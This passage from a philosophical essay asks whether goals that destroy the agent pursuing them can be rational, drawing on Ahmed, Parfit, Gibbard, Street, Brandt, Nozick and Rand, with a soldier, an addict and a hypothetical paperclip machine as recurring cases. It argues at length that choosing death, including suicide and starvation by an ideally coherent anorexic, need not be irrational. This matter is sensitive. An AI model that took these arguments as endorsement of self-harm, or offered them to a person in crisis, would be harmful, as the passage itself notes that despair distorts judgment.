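His example of a failure is a guest at a party. When the guest chooses between two amounts of wine, he always takes the larger, but when he can choose none, one or two glasses, he wants exactly one. The host offers him a glass and, if he accepts, a second. Once the guest has accepted the first glass, he is choosing between one and two, so he takes two. He therefore ends up with either none or two. If the host offered beforehand to cut him off after one glass, a guest with foresight would agree, even though he could have just one anyway by declining the second.

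Ahmed uses the same idea to test ends. Any set of outcomes can be divided into smaller menus, which may overlap but together contain exactly the same outcomes. A menu is safe if the agent would also take from the full set anything it would take from that menu. The agent's ends are rational if every such division includes at least one safe menu. If a division has none, an agent that must pick a menu and then an item from it risks getting something it did not want, whichever menu it picks. The guest's ends fail this test when his options are divided into a menu with no wine and a menu of one or two glasses. He would take nothing from the first and two glasses from the second, and he wanted neither. Ahmed also proves that an agent whose ends pass always has some way of choosing means that will get it an outcome it wants.

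Two well-known principles are together enough to guarantee a pass:

- **Alpha:** if an agent would choose something from a large menu, it would also choose it from any smaller menu that includes it.
- **Beta:** if an agent would choose either of two things from a small menu, and would choose one of them from a larger menu that includes everything on the small one, it would choose the other from the larger menu too.

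The guest violates alpha, because he would choose one glass from the full range but not from a menu of one or two.

Suppose an agent satisfies both principles but fails the test. Then some set of outcomes can be divided into menus, none of which is safe. At least one of these menus must contain an outcome, y, that the agent would choose from the full set. By alpha, the agent would also choose y from that menu. Since the menu is not safe, the agent would also choose from it some outcome, x, that it would not choose from the full set. But since the agent would choose both x and y from the menu, and y from the full set, beta implies that it would choose x from the full set as well. This is a contradiction, so an agent that satisfies both principles passes the test.

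Ahmed thinks rationality requires neither principle, because some ends violate both and are still rational. Gustafsson argues that circular preferences are always irrational. Self-destroying goals can meet even this stricter standard, so we can assess them without settling the dispute.

### Putting one's own destruction first

Suppose the paperclip machine ranks every possible outcome from best to worst, perhaps with some ties. The ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of outcomes. It is also transitive, so if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. The machine always chooses whichever available outcome ranks highest. It ranks "destroyed, goal achieved" first, "intact, goal nearly achieved" second, and "destroyed, goal not achieved" last.

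The machine satisfies alpha, because if nothing on a large menu ranks above an outcome, nothing on a smaller menu will either. It also satisfies beta. If two outcomes both rank highest on a small menu, they are tied, so if one ranks highest on a larger menu, the other does too. Ahmed's result then implies that the machine's ends are rational by his definition. A money pump can't exploit the machine either, because a transitive ranking contains no cycles.

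The party guest has a reason to let the host cut him off, because otherwise he will not have just the one glass he wants. But if an engineer offered the machine a lock to stop it from ever dismantling itself, the machine would refuse, because without the lock it will later take itself apart, which is exactly what it would have chosen at the start.

The soldier's ranking is different, but it passes for the same reason. He would most like everyone to live, including himself. Once the grenade has landed, that is no longer possible, and the best remaining outcome is that the others live and he dies.

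Alpha and beta depend only on the pattern of an agent's choices, not on what the outcomes are. Swapping "destroyed" and "intact" throughout the machine's ranking would not change whether it satisfies them. If the machine fails any test based only on this pattern, so does an agent that has the same pattern of choices but puts its own survival first.

An agent can have rational ends and still choose bad means. If the machine took itself apart before using up the other metal, and so made fewer paperclips, its choices would fail Ahmed's test. His main definition also assumes that the agent knows where its choices will lead, and the soldier may not know this. Ahmed sketches an extension to uncertain choices and shows that it supports a principle close to one proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two gambles pay the same prize in some circumstances, that shared prize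 should not affect which gamble the agent prefers. The principle allows an agent to want any prize most, as long as its preferences between gambles fit together in this way.

### The self-torturer

People who ruin themselves one step at a time may still seem to show what is wrong with self-destruction. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man he called the self-torturer accepts $10,000 each time he raises an electric current by one small setting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, if the man's preferences were transitive, he would have to prefer setting 2 to setting 0, then setting 3 to setting 0, and so on up to setting 1,000, but he does not prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. Quinn thought that most people are like the self-torturer in some way. For example, one more bite of food gives them pleasure and makes no visible difference to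 their figure, but many bites do make a visible difference.

Ahmed analyses a version that lasts 100 weeks and leaves the man a millionaire in constant agony. Three facts produce this outcome: the man prefers each setting to the one below it, he accepts every offer, and he would not have chosen the top setting if offered all of them at the start. The usual diagnosis is that his tastes are irrational, because the first and third facts together violate alpha. If he would choose a lower setting from the whole range, alpha requires him to be willing to choose it over the next one up, and he is not.

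Ahmed thinks that these tastes are quite natural and can pass his test. A self-torturer might be content with any setting except the highest when he has more than two to choose from, but take the lower one when he has to choose between two settings that are at least two steps apart. These tastes are rational by Ahmed's criterion, even though the man prefers every setting to the one just below it. But he cannot rationally accept every offer.

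Others also think he should stop, but for different reasons. Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner considers how things will look at the end of the plan and at stages along the way, and generally avoids changing the plan in ways he will regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think a prior plan is unnecessary. If someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web, one more second of browsing never makes the difference, but she has to stop in time to finish the memo. Exactly when she stops doesn't matter, as long as at some point she does something other than what seems best at that moment. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, argues that advancing might satisfy the man's preferences better every time and still not always be what he ought to do.

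These philosophers disagree about where the self-torturer goes wrong, but none of their explanations depends on his being destroyed. Suppose another man has a device whose highest setting is fatal, and his only goal is to leave his family as much money as possible. From the beginning, he prefers dying and leaving them $10 million to every other outcome. He accepts all 1,000 offers and dies, which is the outcome he would have chosen at the start. His preferences are not circular, and his choices pass Ahmed's test.

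Bratman's concern with regret would not rule out this man's goal either. He will not regret anything once he is dead, and if his goal stays the same, he need not regret anything before then. He may be in great pain near the end, but he expected that and thought the money was worth the pain.

### Prudence

Many people would say that this man cares too little about his own future. This criticism does not depend on any conflict among his preferences. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a rational person cares equally about all the times of his life, so a good does not matter less merely because it comes later. Thomas Nagel later argued that if someone will have a reason to do something, he already has a reason to prepare for it. For example, someone who will need to speak Italian next summer has a reason to start learning it now. For Nagel, someone who ignores such reasons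 fails to see the present as one time among others in a single life.

This equal concern is called temporal neutrality, and few people have it. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, discusses Parfit's example of a patient who wakes up in hospital with amnesia. She either had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people in her place would hope they had already had the longer operation.

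Dougherty argues that this preference for having one's pains in the past is irrational, because it makes people revise their judgments for no good reason. His character Victoria is deciding whether to sunbathe or mow the lawn. An hour of sunbathing is worth 10 units to her. Mowing is worth 5, because a tidy lawn is worth 15 but the work is worth minus 10, so she sunbathes. Afterwards she gives past pleasures and pains only a fifth of their former weight, so the sunbathing is now worth 2 and the mowing would have been worth 13. She regrets her choice, although she has learned nothing new about either option.

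A similar conflict can make people vulnerable to exploitation. Parfit imagined a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, but does care about it when Tuesday comes. Ahmed describes how someone could take advantage of him. Suppose the man expects 5 units of pain on Tuesday and 5 on Wednesday. On Monday he agrees to take 3 more on Tuesday in return for 1 less on Wednesday, which leaves him with 8 and 4. On Tuesday morning he cares about both days equally, so he has no objection to moving 2 units from Tuesday to Wednesday. He now faces 6 on each day instead of the original 5. But Ahmed points out that this works only because the man's attitude to Tuesday changes when it arrives. If he never cared about Tuesdays, even while they were happening, nobody could exploit him in this way.

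An agent that will not exist on Tuesday cannot be exploited through changing its mind then. If tonight's dose kills an addict, he will make no later choice that conflicts with taking it. So the argument from exploitation gives an agent no reason to care about years it will not live to see.

If prudence means equal concern for all the times at which one will exist, it does not cover the years one loses by dying. An addict who ruins his health tonight and lives miserably for another thirty years is imprudent, but oddly, if the dose kills him, he has not neglected any part of his future. Defenders of prudence can avoid this result by comparing whole lives. Dougherty cites David Brink's view that the timing of a good or harm in a life matters only if it affects the value of that life. The addict then has a prudential reason not to take the dose if the longer life he could have without it would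 be better than the short one he will have with it.

That seems the right thing to say about the addict, but it goes beyond temporal neutrality. It requires a view about what makes one life better than another, and on some views a short life is better than a long one full of agony. It also concerns only what is good for the agent. The soldier can agree that a longer life would be better for him and still think that the other lives matter more. Parfit pointed out a difficulty here for the Self-interest Theory, which requires impartiality between times but not between people. A defender who says that the timing of a good cannot matter has to explain why it should matter so much whose good it is.

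The machine may not have a life that can go well or badly for it. The closest it can come to temporal neutrality is to give every paperclip equal weight, no matter when it exists. That weighting favours dismantling itself, because the last few paperclips will exist only after the machine is gone. A machine whose goal counted only the paperclips that exist during its own lifetime would have a reason to stay intact, but it would not be temporally neutral.

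## Coherent agents with ruinous aims

If rationality requires only coherence, an agent with consistent preferences is rational however badly things turn out for it. Critics of this view imagine people who are fully consistent and still seem to be making a terrible mistake. The philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks the critics are wrong, calls these people "ideally coherent eccentrics."

### A coherent preference for starvation

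In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard describes a woman who would rather starve to death than weigh enough to stay alive. She has full information, including that she will die, and her preferences do not conflict. Gibbard calls her an ideally coherent anorexic.

She has weighed everything else she wants and still puts being thin first, so unlike the addict, she is not sacrificing most of what she wants for a little of it. Hume could find no false belief behind her preference, and the outcome is not one she would have rejected at the start. So either she is not irrational, or rationality requires more than coherence.

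*Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism* (Sinnott-Armstrong, 1993) describes Gibbard's view that calling an act rational expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it, rather than stating a fact. Someone who calls the woman's choice irrational is therefore expressing norms that forbid it, and does not have to find any inconsistency in her. This explains how people can still disagree about her after agreeing on all the facts, but it does not settle who is right.

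It also leaves unclear what makes a norm more than a personal commitment. A teetotaller can accept a norm against drinking without thinking that people who drink are irrational. Gibbard answers that people who regard a norm as a requirement of rationality also accept a higher norm that requires accepting the first. So a critic of the woman must accept a norm in favour of eating and a second norm that requires her to accept the first. Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the second norm might also be only a personal commitment, and so might a third norm supporting the second. He argues that people who believe in independent facts about what is rational avoid this regress, though he grants that there may be no such facts.

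Gibbard's character is invented, and philosophers' conclusions about her do not carry over to people with anorexia nervosa. Gadsby (2025), in *Pathologizing Values*, discusses a patient who does not believe the risk of death applies to them. Many patients also have false beliefs about their body size that are very hard to correct. Such patients lack the full information that Gibbard's character has. Her preference would also survive any amount of reflection, whereas a patient's may change with treatment.

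But anorexia is not simply a mistake about facts either. In *Medical Paternalism, Anorexia Nervosa, and the Problem of Pathological Values*, Evans reports that patients tend to endorse their symptoms on reflection, and that clinicians in the United States and Britain regularly find them legally competent to make their own decisions. Evans compares them to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. In both cases, forced life-saving treatment would override a long-held commitment about what is worth dying for. Evans does not conclude that doctors should always respect such values, and a doctor need not show that a patient's preferences are incoherent before deciding to treat them.

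### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit describes a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational even though it will not kill him, because the fact that some agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

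The Tuesday man cannot defend his preference as a matter of taste. Parfit agrees that likes and dislikes of sensations cannot be irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many people cannot stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar sounds. The Tuesday man has no unusual taste of this kind. He prefers the operation that he himself will find more painful. Even that preference can be reasonable if someone wants to do penance or become tougher, but he has no such purpose.

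Parfit expects the objection that the case is too bizarre to discuss usefully, so he also describes people closer to normal. One cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year and half as much about anything later, so he would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Another gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home and ignores those a quarter of a mile further out. Many people care more about the near future and about their neighbours, but these two men draw arbitrary lines. Parfit thinks the clearest cases of irrational concern depend in this way on a "purely positional" property, such as a date or a distance.

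These examples support what Parfit calls the Critical Present-aim Theory. He distinguishes three theories that make what people have most reason to do depend on their present desires. On the Instrumental Theory, they should do what would best fulfil their actual desires. On the Deliberative Theory, they should do what would best fulfil the desires they would have if they knew the facts and were thinking clearly. The Critical Theory adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and provide no reason for acting, and that there may be others that everyone is rationally required to have. On this theory, people who know the facts and whose desires are not open to this criticism have most reason to do what would best fulfil those desires. Parfit uses "irrational" broadly, to mean open to rational criticism, and allows that some desires are more open to it than others.

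Richard Yetter Chappell asks in *Reflecting on Irrational Desires* (2007) how the Critical Theory differs from the Deliberative Theory. A defender of the Deliberative Theory might say that nobody thinking clearly would have the Tuesday man's preference. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the definition must already include a judgment about which desires are irrational, so the defender has conceded the point. If it is a prediction about psychology, it may be false. It would be false of Gibbard's character, who is thinking clearly and still prefers to starve.

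It is less obvious why she would be irrational under the Critical Theory. She draws no arbitrary line, because thinness is not a positional property like falling on a Tuesday. Parfit also says that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, but he counts many things as worth wanting. He borrows Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon simply because he likes the idea, and calls this "an excellent whim". By that standard, wanting to be thin is not irrational. But the woman wants to be thin more than she wants to live, and criticising her for that requires a view about how much each is worth. Adams (1989) thinks Parfit argues persuasively that ultimate aims can be irrational, but finds him less helpful on whether there are general criteria for judging them.

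### Street's defence

Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She defends a view she calls Humean constructivism, on which all of an agent's reasons depend on what that agent values. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. Roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if the judgment that it is a reason stands up to scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

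People can still be wrong about their reasons on this view, and often are. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, gives the example of Laura, who is about to order bluefin tuna. She may not know that the species is endangered, or she may know it but fail to connect it with her belief that one shouldn't eat endangered species. Either way, she is mistaken by her own standards. She could even be wrong because she has never imagined that there might be a reason not to order the tuna, provided she values being imaginative about such things.

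When someone's judgments conflict, Street thinks the more deeply held one takes precedence. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes her example of a woman who thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, and also to live a long and healthy life. The chili contains nuts, to which she is allergic. Her judgment about a long life and many of her other judgments support each other, so she has reason to leave the chili alone. This answer is plausible for most people. But by the same rule, an agent whose deepest commitment was to being thin would have reason not to eat. Street accepts consequences of this kind. Guardo reports that she thinks there could be an ideally coherent Caligula with conclusive reasons to torture people for fun.

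The same paper on indeterminacy raises a problem for Street about incoherent people. Suppose someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad, and also judges the reverse. She is fully aware of the conflict and holds neither judgment more deeply. On Street's view, neither is a genuine judgment, so she seems to have no reason to choose either dish. If someone were torn in this way about whether to eat at all, Street's theory would seem to imply that she had no reason to eat, which is even harder to believe.

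Street's defence of the Tuesday man depends on imagining him in detail. In one version, he starts to mind the pain when Tuesday comes, so his earlier and later selves are in conflict. In the other, which is the version Ahmed thinks nobody could exploit, he does not mind the pain even while feeling it.

Street calls the second man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history made him this way. On Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals might be. He feels it, but it does not upset him, and he expects this when he plans. Street thinks readers who know all these details will find Indy very unusual but not obviously irrational.

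### Chappell's reply

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that Street has changed Parfit's case. Indy becomes detached from pain on Tuesdays whether or not he knows what day it is. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He prefers to have his pains when they will not make him suffer, which is an ordinary preference. Parfit's man, by contrast, is supposed to discriminate between pains that differ only in their date.

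To separate the two preferences, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the operators will prevent his detachment from protecting him, perhaps by brainwashing him into believing it is Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is truly indifferent to it, but then he no longer looks reasonable.

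Chappell is right that Indy is not the man Parfit described. A similar change would make Gibbard's character easier to understand. If hunger did not hurt her and being thin filled her with joy, her choice might look like an extreme way of pursuing happiness. But she would then be a different character from Gibbard's, who might get no joy from being thin.

The reply does not show that someone who chose the intense suffering would be making a mistake by his own standards. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems, intuitively, as irrational as ever. Street could agree that it seems so and still deny that any standard outside the man's own values makes him wrong. The exchange therefore removes one attractive defence of the Tuesday man but leaves open whether rationality requires more than coherence.

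Intuitions about such alien characters may not be very reliable either. Hopster describes experiments in which people treated moral judgments as binding on members of their own culture, but became more relativist about people with very different ways of life and about extraterrestrials. Although the experiments were about morality rather than rationality, if people think similarly about both, their confidence that the Tuesday man is irrational may depend on picturing him as an ordinary human.

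Some Humeans want to criticise more than Street does. Julia Driver, in a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (2017), edited by Kirchin, argues that moral reasons depend on features that social creatures share, such as the capacity for sympathy, rather than on an individual agent's quirks. On her account, a person has a reason to care about others because anyone judging from a suitably corrected point of view would approve of it. If a Humean extended this account from morality to prudence, Gibbard's character might have a reason to eat that did not depend on her own values. A machine without these human features would still not be open to this criticism. Driver acknowledges that an account like hers may be circular, because it may build approval of concern for others into its description of human nature.

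### Changing one factor at a time

Gibbard's character dies because of what she wants, but her death alone may not make her aim irrational. Suppose a prisoner refuses food, knowing that the government will release hundreds of innocent people only after he has died. Like her, he knowingly starves for something he values more than his life. Some people would think he was wrong to do it, but few would call him irrational.

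The soldier on the grenade is a similar case. Parfit discusses someone who chooses a painful death to save several other people, although the rest of his life would have been well worth living and he would have felt no remorse at letting them die. The Self-interest Theory implies that this choice is irrational, but Parfit thinks that caring more about several other people's survival than about one's own is no less rational than giving priority to oneself. He offers little support for this beyond its plausibility, and Adams quotes his later remark that it "hardly deserves the name" of an argument. But most people would find it much harder to believe that every hero who knowingly dies for others is irrational than to accept Parfit's view.

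Suppose doctors could keep the woman alive for decades at her chosen weight, always hungry and too weak to leave her bed, and she preferred this to a comfortable life at a healthy weight. Anyone who thought her original preference irrational would presumably think the same of this one. The Tuesday man's aim wouldn't kill him either, because he will survive his operation and might live to be ninety. If either of them is irrational, an aim doesn't have to destroy the person pursuing it to be irrational. The cases of the prisoner and the soldier suggest that such destruction isn't enough to make an aim irrational, either.

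The woman's death still matters to how people judge her. If wanting to be thin only led her to skip dessert, nobody would object. Death is normally an enormous loss, and accepting it requires a much better reason than skipping dessert does. But decades of agony would also be an enormous loss, perhaps a worse one. People seem to be judging whether the aim is worth what is lost by pursuing it. Humean instrumentalists hold that people can judge this by reason only by reference to what the agent wants.

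Parfit had heard that certain couples killed themselves at the height of their ecstasy so that it would never fade, and he thought their desire was unusual but not clearly irrational. That seems too generous, because ecstasy always fades and people usually find a great deal to live for afterwards. But this objection, too, is that the couples gave up far too much to avoid something that was not very bad.

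A critic could make the weaker claim that self-destruction, unlike staying alive, always needs a reason. Robert Nozick similarly suggested that it is irrational to prefer death for no reason. Even if he was right, the soldier and the prisoner have reasons, and Gibbard's character thinks she does.

### Whether death can be compared with life

All these judgments assume that a person can weigh death against other things. Philip Devine denied this in *The Ethics of Homicide* (1978). He argued that to choose something rationally, people must know what they are choosing, either from their own experience or from others who have experienced it or something very like it. Nobody can know in this way what being dead is like, so Devine concluded that choosing death over a painful life cannot be rational.

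The argument that nobody can compare death with life seems to prove too much. If it worked, it would be a serious objection to any agent whose final goal was its own destruction, since the agent would not know what it wanted. But preferring to stay alive would then have no better basis than preferring to die. The soldier's choice would face the same objection, because he has to weigh his own death against the deaths of the people around him.

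Richard Brandt had already avoided this problem in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975). He argues that someone considering suicide is choosing between a future in which he dies soon and others in which he dies later. All of these futures end in death, so he can compare them without knowing what being dead is like. He has to ask what the additional months or years would contain and whether he would want them. People make the same kind of comparison when they decide whether to have an exhausting treatment that may prolong their lives.

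Brandt's answer to the problem of comparison is convincing, but making the comparison well is very difficult. He thinks the rational choice is the one a person would make if they used all the available information as well as possible and took account of all their desires, including future ones. He warns that depression interferes with this by making good outcomes seem less likely than they are, and by making things the person used to enjoy, and may well enjoy again, seem unattractive. Someone in despair can therefore feel certain about the future and be wrong. The claim that a suicide could in principle be rational does not support the judgment of a person in a crisis, which may be temporary and may have a treatable cause.

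Brandt's requirement to consider later desires also applies to Gibbard's character. She may know that if she ate and recovered, she would come to care about other things and be glad she had lived. On Brandt's view, she should take those future desires into account, even though she will never have them if she starves. This criticism would fail if Gibbard stipulated that the character would regret her recovery for the rest of her life. But if she would be glad of it, she needs to explain why only her present desires should count.

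## Whether every agent must value its own existence

An agent has to exist in order to pursue anything. Some philosophers have tried to derive from this truism a requirement that every agent value its own existence, whatever else it wants. If they succeeded, a critic could tell Gibbard's character that she had gone wrong without having to say how much a life is worth compared with being thin. By wanting anything at all, she and the paperclip machine would already have committed themselves to valuing their own existence.

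The simplest argument that every agent must value its own existence has two premises. Anyone who has a goal must want whatever is necessary for pursuing it, and existing is necessary for pursuing any goal. These premises imply that anyone with a goal must want to exist, but they don't show how long anyone must want to exist, or that anyone must want existence for its own sake. Suppose an agent has only one goal, which requires the agent's help until time t and will then be complete. The agent has a reason to survive until t. The soldier must reach the grenade alive, so he has good reason to avoid being shot on the way. The machine must keep some of its tools working until it has fed in the last piece of metal it can reach. After t, the agent's existence no longer serves the goal, and if the agent's own end completes the goal, surviving past t would mean failing.

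A critic of self-destroying goals must therefore show that an agent that needs to exist to pursue its goals must also value its existence as an end, or want it to continue for ever. Needing something does not usually commit anyone to valuing it in either of these ways. A climber needs her rope until she is off the mountain, and may take great care of it, but she need not value it for its own sake or mind throwing it away afterwards. Robert Nozick, Ayn Rand, Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard offered arguments that might seem to show that an agent's existence is different.

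### Nozick's presumption in favour of life

In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick suggests that rationality requires more than the efficient pursuit of given goals, and proposes conditions on the goals themselves. One condition is that a rational person prefers that the preconditions for her making choices be met, unless she has a particular reason not to. Being alive is one of those preconditions, so Nozick concludes that preferring to be dead for no reason at all is irrational.

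Nozick's condition is plausible because the ability to choose is useful for almost anything one might turn out to want, so someone who gave it up for nothing would be throwing away something valuable. But this explanation does not apply to every imaginable agent. Suppose an agent wants to be dead, wants nothing else, and never will. Its ability to choose serves no other preference, so it is hard to say what of value it would be throwing away. Nozick could reply that the agent still has no reason to want to be dead. But it has no reason to want to be alive either, and his condition requires a reason only for wanting to be dead.

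Whether Nozick's condition counts against most self-destroying goals depends on whether a final goal counts as a "particular reason". A Humean instrumentalist would say that it does, so the soldier, the machine and Gibbard's character all have reasons to prefer their own destruction. On this reading, the condition counts against only an agent whose final goal is its own destruction. Even that agent could reply that wanting something for its own sake means wanting it for no further reason, so the machine can no more justify wanting paperclips than the agent can justify wanting to be destroyed.

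Someone who thinks reasons come from independent value would read the clause more strictly, so that the soldier would pass and the machine would not. But the critic then relies on a judgment about the worth of paperclips, which the condition was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nozick's condition also leaves open how good the reason has to be. A man who would rather die than be seen in brown shoes meets it, because he has a particular reason for preferring death, even though the reason is ridiculous. The condition is therefore a presumption in favour of life that almost any reason can defeat. This makes it easy to accept but of little use for criticising people who die for something.

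### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand (1905–1982) made a much bolder claim, that nothing can be a value at all except to a being that can die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010), she thought that philosophers should ask why anyone needs values before they argue about which values to accept. Her answer runs roughly as follows:

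1. A value is something that an agent acts to gain or keep.
2. An agent can act to gain or keep something only if it faces an alternative.
3. The basic alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it.
4. So only living things can have values.
5. A living thing's life is its ultimate value, and all its other values are means to it.

To support the claim that only living things can have values, Rand asks her readers to imagine an immortal robot that moves about but cannot be damaged or changed in any way. She says it would have nothing to lose, and so could have no interests or goals. Moen (2012), in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, explains that for Rand, talking about value apart from life is like talking about funerals in a world without deaths. On this view, a self-destroying goal would involve a kind of confusion, because goals make sense only as serving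 the agent's life, and the agent would be using one to end it.

Nozick criticised this argument in a 1971 article, more than twenty years before he proposed his own condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one objection is that Rand simply assumes that a non-living thing cannot be harmed. Real robots sometimes break because they have worked badly, so they do seem to have something to lose by their own actions. The paperclip machine is such a robot, and until its final stage it has to look after itself as carefully as any animal.

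Moen argues that being destructible is neither sufficient nor necessary for having values. He imagines a robot that can act to avoid destruction but cannot feel anything. Nothing would matter to it, he thinks, and its activities would just be "moving stuff around". He then imagines a robot that can never cease to exist but has the full range of human emotions. It would be very sad if its house burned down, so it has a reason not to set fire to it. A defender of Rand might object that pleasure and pain exist to keep animals alive and would be pointless in something that could not die. Moen replies that they would still be possible even if they were pointless.

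He also gives a human example, in which a patient about to have surgery can buy an anaesthetic for $5. If she doesn't, the nurses will strap her down, the surgeon will put in earplugs, and the operation will go just as well. Her survival does not depend on her choice, but she has an excellent reason to pay.

Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand, defended her argument in a 1977 letter to Nozick, later published on the Ayn Rand Society's blog, Check Your Premises. He imagines that the indestructible robot gathers stones into piles, and asks what would make the piles its goal rather than a mere effect of its movements, like its footprints. A beating heart both circulates blood and makes a noise. We can call circulating blood its function partly because this keeps the animal alive, whereas the noise does not. Nothing keeps the robot alive, since nothing could kill it, so Binswanger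 thinks we have no basis for calling any of its effects a goal.

Another way to tell a goal from an effect is to see whether the agent restores the result when someone undoes it. If the robot gathered the stones again after someone scattered them, but did nothing when someone swept away its footprints, it would be natural to conclude that it was trying to make piles, even without knowing whether it could die. Rand's robot could not pass this test because nothing can change it in any respect, so it could not register that anyone had moved the stones. It has no goals because it cannot respond to anything, and an immortal robot that could respond might have many.

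Binswanger could rely instead on his point that the robot feels no pleasure or pain, so the outcome makes no difference to it. This is a better reason for denying that the robot has values, and Fehige would probably agree with it. But then having values depends on having feelings, and an agent with feelings might care about something more than its own survival.

Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, divides Rand's reasoning into thirteen steps and finds eight flaws in it. He denies, for instance, that value requires an alternative. If he were certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow and could do nothing to stop it, the money would still be valuable. He also points out that "value" can mean either what someone cares about or what is actually good. It is more or less true that people care about whatever they act to gain or keep, but this doesn't show whether those things are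 good. It is false that whatever people act to gain or keep is good, because they often pursue things that are bad for them, as Rand herself insisted.

### From a means to an end

If Rand was right that only living things can have values, then life is a means to everything a person values. It doesn't follow that they ought to value life most, or even for its own sake. People also need oxygen for everything they do, but that doesn't make breathing the purpose of life. The philosopher Eric Mack made a similar objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone could accept everything Rand says about the concept of value and still treat survival as a means to a life devoted to the glory of God or to the environment.

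According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rand holds that consistently pursuing any ultimate end other than one's own life would lead to death. Binswanger argues that there is no "spare time" in regard to life, because whatever does not help a person survive uses up energy and resources and so works against survival, even if ten minutes of it would not be fatal. But Moen observes that Kantians and utilitarians, who have other ultimate ends, seem to stay alive. The argument also fails against a self-destroying goal, because an agent with such a goal already knows that it leads to death, and would have to see that as an objection only if it had already accepted life as the ultimate end.

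Other defenders of Rand have tried to show that rejecting life as one's ultimate value involves a contradiction. Nathaniel Branden, who founded the Objectivist movement with her, said so without explaining why in detail. Moen takes the missing reasoning from the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen, who sets it out in order to reject it. According to this argument, nobody can consistently value something without valuing what makes valuing possible. Life makes valuing possible, so even a person who would prefer not to live implicitly accepts the value of life.

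Moen grants for the sake of argument that everyone who acts must value life to some extent, but Branden needed to show that they must value it above everything else. A hedonist, whose ultimate aim is pleasure, can without contradiction love life passionately and abhor death, since the dead have no pleasures. The soldier can likewise value his life and want to keep it, while valuing the lives of the people around him more.

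Irfan Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle of non-contradiction, according to which nothing can both be and not be so at the same time and in the same respect. Nobody can prove this principle, but people who argue against it have to rely on it, and they can escape it only by giving up reasoning. Khawaja thinks that people can likewise escape the value of life only by giving up self-preservation altogether. Moen replies that this is a false choice, because one can put something else above life without ceasing to value life. The comparison also fails because a person who argues against the principle of non-contradiction still needs it after the argument is over, since they want their conclusion to remain true, whereas a person who acts to bring about their own death no longer needs to be alive once they have succeeded.

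Rand did not think that everyone must value their life. She held that ethics begins with a choice to live, and that if a man does not make that choice, "nature will take its course." Binswanger takes this to mean that the choice comes before morality, so nobody can say that one ought to make it. If so, Rand's theory cannot show that an agent is wrong to choose to exist only until the last paperclip is finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a worse implication: if people need morality only for long-term survival, and choosing death is not immoral, then a suicide bomber does nothing wrong in killing innocent people.

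Rasmussen avoids this result by denying that the value of life depends on a choice. He argues that life is an end in itself because it is a process that keeps itself going. Moen answers that this is a biological claim, and that what human bodies tend to do is not always what people ought to do. Allan Gotthelf, another defender of Rand, accepts that the value of life depends on a choice but denies that the choice is optional in the way that choosing between vanilla and chocolate ice cream is. Either flavour serves the purpose of someone who wants ice cream, but the choice to live has no purpose behind it by which one could judge living and not living equal. In his view, someone who makes a basic choice not to live has not deliberated about it and is "simply" shutting down. This does not fit a hunger striker who spends weeks thinking about whether to go on, or a machine that has calculated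 its own dismantling in exact detail.

Moen's own solution is that happiness ultimately makes life worth living, and that it is rational to choose to live if and only if one has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. He gives the example of a prisoner who will be executed at noon tomorrow and can choose between a lethal injection, which takes ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. If life were the ultimate value, the prisoner ought to choose crucifixion. Rand would not have accepted this, because she said she meant the kind of life proper to a rational being. In a 1936 letter she wrote that any quick death was preferable to a "living death". Moen and Huemer reply that she was not entitled to this richer notion of life, because her argument concerns only the difference between existing and not existing. In any case, once she allows that some ways of living are worse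 than death, a short life may be better than a long one, and her theory no longer condemns self-destruction as such.

Moen's theory would still count against the soldier if he had a happy life ahead of him, because it holds that each agent's own happiness is what ultimately matters for that agent. But the soldier may reject this claim about value. The theory would not count against the paperclip machine, which has no feelings and so, on this theory, would have no values to be mistaken about.

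### Spinoza on what can destroy a thing

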